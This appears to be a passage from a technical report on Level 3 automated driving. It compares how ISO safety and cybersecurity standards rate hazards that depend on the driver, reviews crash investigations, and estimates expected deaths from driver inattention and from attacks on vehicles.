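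Moving to Level 4 removes the takeover problem, at least while the car stays within its operational design domain, but moving back to Level 2 does not. Drivers are tempted to look away in a Level 2 car that feels like a Level 3 car, yet they remain responsible for catching every error, and the car may lack the backup steering and brakes that Level 3 needs. Level 3 is probably safer for a driver who would watch a film in either car, and Level 2 is safer only for drivers who supervise.

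Some manufacturers are continuing with Level 3, and General Motors still plans its "eyes-off" system. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) and Vimal's *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (2026) show Volkswagen pursuing the technology in China, where its test permit for Hefei also allows large-scale data collection. This data could answer questions about rare faults that simulators can't. But if trained testers sit behind the wheel, the trials won't show how an owner responds after months of watching films while the car drives.

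UN rules require the car to deal with sudden obstacles itself, and to stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. On the regulators' view, critics exaggerate how much Level 3 relies on the driver, because if the driver does nothing, the car stops rather than crashes. This is a good answer for problems the car detects, but it doesn't cover failures it misses, or drivers who respond too quickly and swerve into another vehicle.

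The reply is much more convincing at low speeds. In a traffic jam at 60 km/h, the car can stop in about 35 metres at the UN's normal braking limit, and the drivers behind expect stationary cars. At 130 km/h it needs about 160 metres and may stop in a lane where nobody expects it. The case for keeping Level 3 is therefore much better for the slow motorway traffic that the UN first approved than for the higher speeds it allowed later, unless the car can reliably reach the hard shoulder by itself. A car that could do that on every road where the system operates would hardly need the driver as a fallback, and its maker could reasonably aim for Level 4.

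## How vehicle safety and security standards rate a driver-dependent risk

Before selling a Level 3 car, a manufacturer must decide how far it can rely on the driver to prevent a crash. Three international standards guide that decision, each covering dangers with a different cause. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier while its driver watches a film. The table follows the division of topics in ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022).

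| Why the car drifts | Standard | Where the driver enters the rating |
|---|---|---|
| A steering computer fails | ISO 26262 | Controllability |
| The camera works but misreads worn lane markings | ISO 21448 | Controllability, foreseeable misuse, and the design of displays and warnings |
| A hacker alters the steering commands | ISO/SAE 21434 | Only in what the analyst assumes the attack would lead to |

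The driver is equally unprepared in all three cases, but the standards take account of this in different ways.

### Malfunctions

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers electrical and electronic systems that malfunction, not the limits of systems that work as designed. Engineers rate each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, not how often the fault occurs. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, and a higher number means fewer people could avoid the harm.

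The ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, which determines how rigorously the maker must develop and test the system. Level D is the strictest. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for the American road safety regulator, reproduce the standard's lookup table. For ratings above zero, it is equivalent to adding up the three numbers:

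S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Moving from C1 to C3 therefore raises the integrity level as much as moving from light or moderate injuries (S1) to fatal ones (S3).

In the ISO 26262 definition quoted in Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, C2 means that "90% or more of all drivers or other traffic participants" can usually avoid harm. C1 means 99% or more can, and C3 covers anything below 90%. These thresholds come from an annex that offers guidance rather than strict requirements.

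### How a late takeover moves a hazard from B to D

Suppose a fault in the main steering motor leaves a Level 3 car with only a few seconds of backup steering, and the car immediately issues a takeover request. If nobody is steering when the backup runs out, the car leaves its lane at 95 km/h. That could kill someone, so the severity is S3. The car spends much of its time on motorways, so the exposure is E4. The integrity level then depends only on how many drivers can take over in time. It is B if nearly all can (3 + 4 + 1 = 8) and D if fewer than nine in ten can (3 + 4 + 3 = 10).

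The earlier log-normal calculation gives the share of drivers who would begin to act in time if they had been reading.

| Time available | Younger drivers in time | Rating | Older drivers in time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 99.2% | C1, level B | 98.8% | C2, level C |
| 7 s | 95% | C2, level C | 92% | C2, level C |
| 4 s | 67% | C3, level D | 50% | C3, level D |

Losing six seconds changes the hazard's rating from B to D for the younger drivers, although the fault and the possible injuries are the same. Even with ten seconds, the two groups' combined rating depends on a few tenths of a percentage point in the tail of the curve, where the evidence is weakest.

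The table is also optimistic, because it counts drivers as safe once they begin to steer. If they must start steering four seconds before the backup runs out, only about 91% of the younger group and 84% of the older group succeed, even with ten seconds' notice, the UN's usual minimum for a takeover. The older group would then be rated C3, and the hazard level D.

Showing that a hazard qualifies as C1 takes far more drivers than most experiments have. Even if every driver tested avoids harm, an engineer needs 299 of them to be 95% confident that at least 99% of drivers would do the same, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is 0.05 or less. None of the 57 drivers in Liang and colleagues' simulator experiment crashed, which by the same calculation shows only that at least 95% of similar drivers would avoid a crash, enough for C2. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper by practitioners,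 calls controllability the critical factor in the rating and says it is unclear how engineers should build the evidence for it.

### Why Level 3 needs stricter steering and brakes

Brewer and colleagues applied the rating from the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 to a generic lane-centring system at several levels of automation. They split Level 2 according to whether the driver was paying attention.

| Hazard | Level 2, attentive driver | Level 2, inattentive driver | Level 3 |
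|---|---|---|---|
| The car steers too little and leaves its lane | B | D | D |
| The car steers too much and leaves its lane | D | D | D |
| Lane centring stops unexpectedly | B | D | D |
| Control passes improperly between car and driver | B | D | D |

Too much steering gets level D even with an attentive driver, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves too little time to correct it. The other hazards get level B if the driver is attentive and level D if not.

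Brewer and colleagues assumed the worst controllability rating, C3, for inattentive drivers and for all drivers at Level 3, without measuring any takeovers. This assumption is reasonable for a silent failure but may be too pessimistic for a fault that leaves the driver ten seconds to respond.

The stricter rating also affects the parts that carry out the system's commands. In an ordinary car, failing power steering can switch itself off gradually and show a warning. That isn't enough at Level 3, which is why Mercedes said it would need redundant steering and brakes.

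According to *Controllability and Driving Automation* (2025), an SAE paper, parts that contribute nothing to the automation must meet stringent requirements in an automated car, even though their functions and failure modes are the same in any car. This makes them more expensive for suppliers to develop and harder to reuse. However, the same failure can do more harm in an automated car if the driver is reading and doesn't compensate for it.

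Brewer and colleagues advise assuming that a Level 2 driver is inattentive unless a reliable monitoring system can verify otherwise. A carmaker that used such a system to justify a lower rating would need to assess the safety of the system itself. Brewer and colleagues cite a railway device that stops the train if the driver doesn't respond to a prompt, typically within 30 seconds, which some train drivers have learned to reset while lightly asleep.

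### When nothing is broken

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault in the car, from the limits of its sensors or software, gaps in its specification, or misuse the maker could reasonably foresee. The 2022 edition extended the standard to all levels of automation. The standard also covers displays and warnings that leave the user confused, overloaded or inattentive.

The standard distinguishes between direct and indirect misuse. Direct misuse can trigger the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a city and the system misses a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes dangerous behaviour harder to control or its consequences worse. ISO's example is a Level 2 driver who falls asleep. The analysis also covers overconfidence in the system, which can result in misuse.

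Watching a film at Level 3 is neither kind of misuse, because the maker intends drivers to be able to do it. As a result, fewer things have to go wrong before someone gets hurt. In ISO's example of a Level 2 car, the car follows a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the monitoring camera fails to detect the inattention. In a Level 3 car, the wrong path alone may be enough to cause harm, because the driver is allowed to be inattentive and there is no reason for the camera to trigger a warning.

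ISO defines a Level 3 driver as someone who can intervene "within a time span appropriate for the defined non-driving occupation". Taken literally, this means a driver using a laptop should get more time than one listening to the radio, but the definition gives no figures.

Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, applied the standard's 2019 predecessor to a generic Level 3 motorway system. A hazard needed further analysis if it could injure someone and rated above C0 for controllability. Hazards weren't given an integrity level, so one that 2% of drivers can't avoid would need further analysis just as one that 60% can't avoid would. The difference matters later, when the maker must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, for example by setting a maximum number of accidents per kilometre.

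Becker and colleagues found 59 conditions related to the system's limits that could trigger a hazard, and another 22 related to foreseeable misuse. They couldn't determine from crash records how controllable each hazard was, so they assumed that the driver would not intervene in time. They wanted further guidance on Level 3 drivers who take over without understanding the traffic, or who can't respond because they are ill. One of their proposed safety goals was to warn the driver early enough before the system switches off, but they left the number of seconds as "TBD".

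The standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. The experts Becker and colleagues interviewed counted deliberately ignoring a takeover request as such an action. That seems too lenient on the carmaker if the driver has learned to ignore requests after repeated false ones, because the carmaker could have foreseen this and designed the warnings differently.

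### Attacks

ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) covers deliberate attacks. According to the software company itemis, the standard's central method rates how much damage an attack could do and how feasible the attack is. The damage falls into four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy.

Controllability has no separate rating. The safety category follows the severity classes of ISO 26262, which describe injuries, and feasibility covers factors such as the attacker's expertise and equipment. The analyst considers the driver only when working out what the attack would lead to.

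Suppose an attacker sends a false takeover request on a clear motorway. One analyst could assume that the driver will calmly take the wheel, and rate the safety impact as negligible. Another could assume that the driver will swerve into a van, and rate it as severe. Both outcomes are possible, but the method doesn't require either analyst to estimate how many drivers would react in each way.

Ratings of feasibility can also depend on the driver. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) scored physical attacks on a car's perception by how likely someone is to use them, based on factors such as cost, stealth and ease of deployment. They argue that a laser attack is less likely because the equipment can cost about $10,000 and is visible to everyone on the street. But a Level 3 driver may not be watching the road, so a stealth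 score that ignores the level of automation may underestimate the likelihood of crude, visible attacks.

A deceptive road patch is also hard to assign to a single standard. It exploits a weakness in an AI-based algorithm, which ISO 21448 covers, but it is also an attack, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. A carmaker with separate safety and security teams has to make sure that neither leaves the problem to the other.

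### Should trust and awareness have their own ratings?

Under the security standard, a driver's loss of trust or awareness counts only if it leads to harm in one of the standard's four categories. If ransomware locks a screen, an analyst can count the lost function as operational damage, the ransom as financial damage and any stolen data as a loss of privacy, but can't count the driver's loss of trust by itself. Alam and colleagues found that robotaxi passengers felt much less safe after a simulated attack, and they propose assessing effects on people alongside the four existing categories.

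One reason to do this is that the harm may come long after the attack, so an analyst who looks only at immediate effects could miss it. In a hypothetical example, false takeover requests on Monday hurt nobody, so their safety impact looks negligible. By Friday, they have reduced the share of drivers who respond to a genuine request in time from 99% to 89%. That drop moves a hazard rated S3 and E4 from level B to level D, but the carmaker built the system only to level B.

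Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, go further and propose a psychological integrity level. It would depend on people's trust, their sense of control, how predictable they find the car and how well they feel it supports them. They argue that ISO 21448 covers only physical safety, although a physically safe but unusual manoeuvre can still frighten someone. The standard does aim to prevent only physical harm, but it includes confusion and inattention among the causes. The researchers demonstrate their method on a single scenario with a highly automated car, which can't show whether the ratings would predict how people react.

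Another approach is to treat trust as a cause of human error. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, analysed data from 50 drivers, aged 19 to 39, in a Level 3 simulator. On each of four drives, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and on two of them it gave no warning. Trust in automation fell over the experiment, and whether there was a warning had the largest effect on drivers' trust in the car on each drive. The researchers recommend including trust in calculations of the probability of an accident, as a factor that makes human error more or less likely. These results show how failures affect trust, but the calculation would also require an estimate of how much a given change in trust affects the chance of a crash.

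There is also a good case that the present categories are enough. A crash caused by distrust counts under safety, and if distrust makes an owner give up a feature she paid for, the loss is operational or financial. A separate rating for trust could count the same harm twice. Distrust is also sometimes justified after an attack, so a scale that treated every fall in trust as damage would favour carmakers that reassured their customers too soon. There is no agreed threshold for a serious fall in trust, and an analyst could not use the standard to decide whether the loss that Alam and colleagues measured is moderate or severe.

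The case for adding awareness as a category of damage is better than the case for adding trust, but awareness doesn't need its own category. Security analysts could use the existing C0 to C3 scale and state what share of drivers they expect to avoid harm from each attack, both during it and on later journeys. Lost trust would then count when it changes how drivers respond. This would also make it easier to compare an attack on the driver with an attack on the brakes. The main difficulty is the lack of data on people who have owned a Level 3 car for months. Until carmakers have such data, the cautious choice is C3, which Brewer and colleagues assumed for every Level 3 driver.

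## Cognitive and technical threats compared for severity

Controllability ratings are predictions of how drivers will cope. Crash investigators have recorded some drivers' actual responses, but nearly all of their findings concern Level 2 cars or prototypes.

### Crashes that investigators linked to inattention

In March 2018, an Uber test car using an experimental automated driving system hit and killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road in the evening in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, much as a Level 2 driver must. The crash happened about 19 minutes into the operator's drive, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She began to steer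 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 35 centimetres from the pedestrian. The agency also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency.

The largest set of official findings concerns Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, analysed 956 reported crashes for *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It set aside about half of them, for example because there was too little data or the other vehicle was at fault. The remaining 467 crashes included 13 fatal ones, in which 14 people died.

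| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit something in front of it, and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or soften the impact | 211 |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 |
| The car left a slippery road | 145 |

The 211 frontal crashes are the clearest evidence of inattention. The 111 accidental disengagements may involve mode confusion, in which a driver believes the automation is still on. Slippery roads are partly a physical problem, although Tesla recommended against using the system on them. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for the confidence it encouraged. Tesla recalled about two million cars to improve the warnings.

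The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the most recent findings, on two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both involved a Ford using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but not their eyes off the road. In San Antonio, a driver who was probably looking at the navigation screen hit a stationary car at 75 mph (120 km/h). In Philadelphia, a driver who had been drinking and was probably using a phone hit a stationary car at 72 mph and pushed it into another. The speed limit there was 45 mph because of roadworks. The NTSB linked both crashes to overreliance on the automation.

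Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. The NTSB judged that Ford's collision avoidance systems probably could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark. In both cases, the driver of a car ahead had swerved around the same obstacle moments earlier. This suggests that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, though the driver who swerved in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

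Ford's driver monitoring system did little to help. A brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, and it couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB also found that unfamiliarity with the system did not contribute to either crash, so better instructions would probably not have prevented them.

These counts don't measure how often inattention leads to a crash, because nobody records the occasions when a supervising driver prevented one. The NTSB also believes that NHTSA's database of Level 2 crashes is incomplete. Ford, for example, had no reliable way to learn of such crashes, because its cars did not report airbag deployments.

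Some technical faults draw complaints without causing much recorded harm. NHTSA closed a preliminary investigation into Teslas that braked suddenly at speed for no visible reason, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", although it did not rule out a defect.

### Attacks and Level 3 crashes

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious attack on a car causing an injury crash on a public road. In the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026), cybersecurity experts from EU member states report no recorded attack aimed directly at a car's onboard AI. The real incidents they describe involve leaked data, disabled charging stations, and a manufacturer that remotely disabled tractors stolen during the war in Ukraine. The attacks on steering and brakes they cite were researchers' demonstrations.

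Either harmful attacks are very rare or investigators don't recognise them. The Cooperation Group warns that an attack on onboard AI would be hard to prove. In the United States, no federal rule requires Level 2 cars to record data about their automation, and the NTSB found that police and crash investigators often can't get the information they need. If altered road markings sent a car into a barrier while its driver was on the phone, the police could attribute the crash to distraction and would have little reason to look for another cause. But unrecognised attacks probably don't account for much of the recorded harm, since the crashes that the two American agencies examined closely have plausible ordinary causes.

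Even less is known about crashes at Level 3. There seems to be no official investigation like those above of a customer's car that crashed while driving at Level 3. The lack of one is weak evidence of safety because so few of these cars are on the road. NHTSA's 13 fatal crashes came from about two million Teslas, or one for every 156,000 cars. If carmakers had sold 10,000 Level 3 cars, each as likely to be in such a crash as one of those Teslas, the expected number of fatal crashes would be 0.06, with a 94% chance of none. Many of the Teslas had also been on the road for years, so cars in a newer fleet would have had less time to crash.

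### Published severity rankings

Without a record of attacks, researchers have to rank threats by judgement. Eslami and Yu rate their 15 threats to cars with AI agents on four dimensions: the effect on safety, how hard the attack is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the system's goals or its understanding of what the user wants. Each dimension gets 1 to 4 points, so totals run from 4 to 16. They score every threat for human-driven and autonomous cars, and for three levels of "agency", or how independently the AI reasons and acts. The table shows the two threats that target a person, followed by the more technical ones.

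| Threat | Human-driven, low agency | Human-driven, medium | Human-driven, high | Autonomous, low | Autonomous, medium | Autonomous, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwhelming the human | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Human manipulation | 7 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Misuse of the AI's tools | 5 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Gaining unauthorised privileges | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Overloading the system | 4 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
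| Faking an identity | 6 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| False messages between AI agents | 6 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Running malicious code | 6 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

One total for malicious code contains a small error. In the human-driven, high-agency column, the individual ratings add up to 14, not 13.

Overwhelming the human scores lowest or joint lowest of the 15 threats in every column. Human manipulation ties for the highest score in the first two columns, but it scores lower than nearly all the technical threats once the car drives itself.

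This pattern makes sense if the person in an autonomous car never has to act. But Eslami and Yu include no column for Level 3, where the person may still have to take over. Overwhelming a driver just before a takeover could be far more dangerous than any of these scores implies.

The scoring method would understate that danger even with a Level 3 column, because safety accounts for only a quarter of the score. In the autonomous column with medium agency, raising the safety rating for overwhelming the human from medium to critical would lift the threat's total only from 7 to 9. An obvious, one-off attack that killed people would get 4 points for safety but might get only 1 on each of the other three criteria, for a total of 7, which Eslami and Yu class as low.

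Other rankings mostly leave the driver out. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) scores 42 threats for damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and discoverability, then averages the five scores. None of the 42 is about lost awareness or manipulated trust. The closest is a false notice of a software update, which could work by deceiving the owner. It shares the highest average, 3.8, with five other threats, including GPS spoofing and a cloud data breach. Hijacked brakes average 3.4. The brakes and the data breach have the same damage rating, so the ranking is a poor guide to which threat would injure more people.

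*Risk Analysis Study of Fully Autonomous Vehicle* (2019) counts the passenger among the assets at risk, alongside the car's hardware and software, and multiplies the likelihood of each threat by its impact. But a passenger in a fully autonomous car is not expected to take over driving, so the method does not account for a driver who fails to do so.

The NIS Cooperation Group identified 107 risks, and its experts rated 14 of them "critical" in impact and "medium" in likelihood, the highest combination any risk received. None of the 14 is about what the driver notices or believes. The experts focused on malicious acts, so the absence of ordinary inattention doesn't show that they considered it less serious.

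Chakraborty and Chen score the likelihood of eight kinds of physical attack by multiplying ratings for ease of deployment, stealth and cost, each of which is one-third, two-thirds or one. A printed image of a road object scores 1, an adversarial patch 0.67 and a laser 0.04. The same method gives a rough estimate of how much driver inattention could matter. If stealth no longer matters because the driver is watching a film, the patch's score rises to 1 and the laser's to 0.11. The printed image is then nine times as likely to be chosen as the laser, down from 27 times. This is an upper limit, because other road users may still see the equipment and call the police.

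### Can the driver rescue the car from an attack?

Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, argue that a Level 3 driver can take over when someone attacks the car. They reason that real attackers rarely have access to the carmaker's AI model. Without it, attackers can't easily design a subtle attack, so their attempts are easier to detect.

They do not test this on drivers, and the experiments give little support for it. Making an attack easy to see helps only if the driver is looking. Ban and Jeon's drivers knew little about the road while typing, and many of Aliebrahimi's drivers noticed an attack but did not stop the car. The dirty road patch worked too fast for most drivers to correct, even if they recognised it.

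A more limited version of the argument is plausible. Marchiori and colleagues also suggest that software could detect an attack and prompt the driver to take over. They expect crude attacks that disable a system to become easier as cars automate more functions, and a self-check can often detect a blinded sensor. The driver would then get a takeover request and face the same difficulties as with any other.

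### Comparing threats on five criteria

Two threats with the same overall severity can call for quite different defences, so it helps to compare them on each criterion separately.

| Criterion | Ordinary inattention or overtrust | False messages to the driver | Altered signs or road markings | Remote control or a malicious update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm per event | Up to a fatal crash | Usually none, sometimes a crash | Up to a fatal crash | Up to many fatal crashes |
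| Cars reached at once | One | One, or a fleet through a shared server | Those that pass the spot | One, or a whole fleet |
| Skill and access needed | None | Access to displays or alerts | Moderate skill, access to the roadside | High skill, or a supplier's access |
| Detectability | Poor before a crash | Good if the message is clearly false | Poor for the car, better for passers-by | Poor if the attacker hides it well |
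| Ease of repair | Hard, needs redesign | Software fix, but trust may recover slowly | Easy on the spot, harder in the software | Software fix, if updates are still trustworthy |

When a car crashes, the harm depends mainly on its speed and what it hits, and hardly at all on whether the driver was reading or a hacker turned the wheel. But attackers can choose when to act, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulation.

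Driver inattention requires no skill and is very common. In a study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers using Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel triggered a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles (about 5 km) on average.

Taking control of a car's driving functions is much harder than reaching its less protected systems. The Cooperation Group describes researchers in 2023 who started from a Bluetooth connection and had to break through the entertainment system, the wireless chip, the operating system and a security gateway before they reached the networks that control the car. In 2024, a researcher needed only a licence plate number to unlock a car and start its engine through the manufacturer's website, but this did not give control of the steering. An attacker may therefore need less access to mislead the driver than to drive the car, provided that the displays are less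 well protected than the steering.

Technical threats look least serious when judged by how easily they can be repaired. Once engineers find a software flaw, an update can remove it from every car, and UN rules require carmakers to authenticate updates and be able to reverse them. Updates can't make people understand traffic faster, so carmakers can only change the demands on the driver, for example by lowering the top speed or issuing takeover requests earlier. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it immediately opened another to check whether Tesla's new warnings worked. The NTSB considers warnings of limited use and prefers designs that keep drivers engaged, but keeping them engaged would defeat the purpose of Level 3.

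### Compromising a whole fleet

The biggest difference between technical threats and ordinary inattention is how many cars one person can affect at once. In 2015, researchers gained remote control of a car's steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Inattention can also affect an entire fleet through a shared design flaw, and Tesla's recall was larger than the 2015 one. But the crashes NHTSA examined happened one at a time over several years, which gave investigators time to notice a pattern and act. An attacker who had already spread malicious software could trigger it in every infected car at once.

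The Cooperation Group is most concerned about suppliers under pressure from a hostile government. Such a supplier could build a hidden function into its cars or components, or deliver one in a routine update. European approval rules don't adequately cover this risk, partly because the manufacturer verifies the content of its own updates. In 2025, a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop its buses remotely.

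The experts call a deliberate attack of this kind potentially devastating but "not highly likely", because it would ruin the manufacturer's reputation and expose it to legal action. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), published alongside the assessment, recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers.

Few Level 3 cars exist, which limits how many an attacker could reach. However, someone who can lock the steering through an update could do the same to Level 2 cars, which are far more numerous. Level 3 adds a less noticeable form of attack, in which a malicious update leaves the steering and brakes intact but suppresses takeover requests and automatic stops. Thousands of drivers could then keep watching films as their cars approached roadworks.

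### Expected harm

A simple formula combines the number of cars with the driver's chance of recovering:

expected deaths = *N* × *p* × *r* × *h*.

Here *N* is the number of cars reached, *p* is the chance of a dangerous failure in each, *r* is the chance that the driver doesn't recover, and *h* is the average number of deaths per crash.

Suppose there are 100,000 Level 3 cars, each with a 0.1% chance per year of missing a serious hazard without warning. For a malicious update, assume that 5% of the cars are driving themselves on a motorway when an attacker triggers it. For altered road markings, assume that 20 cars pass before someone removes the markings, and that half of those cars drift out of their lane.

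The other two inputs, *h* and *r*, come partly from evidence. The 14 deaths in NHTSA's 467 crashes give an *h* of 0.03. On the Swedish test track, 28% of drivers who had to avoid an obstacle hit it although they were watching the road, so *r* is 0.28 for a driver who watches. The *r* of 0.95 for a driver who looks away is a guess. If the steering locks, *r* is 1 for both.

| Scenario | Cars reached (*N*) | Dangerous failures (*N* × *p*) | Deaths if drivers watch the road | Deaths if drivers look away |
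|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed in one year | 100,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Altered road markings, slow drift | 20 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Malicious update, slow drift | 100,000 | 5,000 | 42 | 143 |
| Malicious update, locked steering | 100,000 | 5,000 | 150 | 150 |

The first row is a yearly total, while the others assume that an attack has happened. Comparing them requires multiplying the deaths from each attack by its chance of happening in a given year. The locked-steering attack would cause as many deaths per year, on average, as missed hazards if it happened once every 53 years. It would be about five times as serious as the missed hazards if it happened once a decade, and about a tenth as serious if it happened once in 500 years.

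Nobody has the data to choose between these frequencies, and the break-even point also depends on the invented failure rate. If cars missed hazards ten times less often, a fleet-wide attack once every 530 years would cause as many deaths on average as the missed hazards. Which kind of threat is worse overall therefore depends largely on how likely a rare attack is. Governments also care about how deaths are spread over time, which averages leave out, because 150 deaths in one afternoon would overwhelm hospitals and three a year would not.

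The table more firmly supports a different conclusion, that it is a mistake to score technical attacks and driver inattention separately as rival threats. In the first three rows, looking away multiplies the number of deaths by about 3.4. A malicious update that makes cars drift slowly would kill 42 people if drivers were watching and 143 if they weren't, so about 100 of the deaths depend on both the attack and the inattention. Halving either the chance of the drift or the chance that the driver fails to correct it would save the same number of lives.

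The BlueCruise crashes followed the same pattern without an attacker. The car did not respond to a stationary vehicle, and the driver did not intervene. Either failure alone would probably not have killed anyone.

It is uncertain how much looking away multiplies deaths. The multiplier is smaller if drivers often fail to respond even when they are watching the road. In Aliebrahimi's study, drivers who were supposed to be monitoring the road failed to stop in 43 of 80 drives. At that failure rate, looking away would multiply deaths by only 1.8.

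A Level 3 car can also compensate by failing less often. With the original figures, it would be as safe as a Level 2 car whose driver is watching the road if it missed less than about 30% as many hazards as the Level 2 car. Backup sensors and stricter development rules might achieve that, but there are too few Level 3 cars on the road to know whether they have.

### Where cognitive and technical threats come apart

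Some technical attacks, such as locking the steering, do the same harm whatever the driver knows. An attack that makes the battery overheat and burn, which the Cooperation Group includes among its 14 top risks, could happen while the car is parked and empty. Driver monitoring and better takeover requests are useless against these attacks, so protection has to come from the car's hardware and software.

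At the other extreme, a driver can crash even though no component has failed. In the formula, *p* then becomes the chance that the driver receives a takeover request. If each of the 100,000 cars makes one genuine request a month, drivers take over 1.2 million times a year. If one takeover in 10,000 ends in a crash because the driver swerves without looking, there are 120 crashes a year, compared with 95 from the missed hazards. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, researchers would have to observe about 30,000 takeovers without a crash, far more than in any simulator study described so far.

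False takeover requests are an attack of this second kind. If an attacker sent one to each of the 5,000 cars that are driving themselves, and one driver in 37 crashed, as happened after the ransomware message in the Coventry simulator, there would be about 135 crashes and four deaths. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single simulated crash, but it suggests that an attacker who controls both the steering and the warnings could do much more harm through the steering. False requests would have to be 37 times as frequent as steering attacks to kill as many people. They might be if the warnings are much easier to reach, so carmakers have good reason to protect the warnings even though a single false request usually does no harm.
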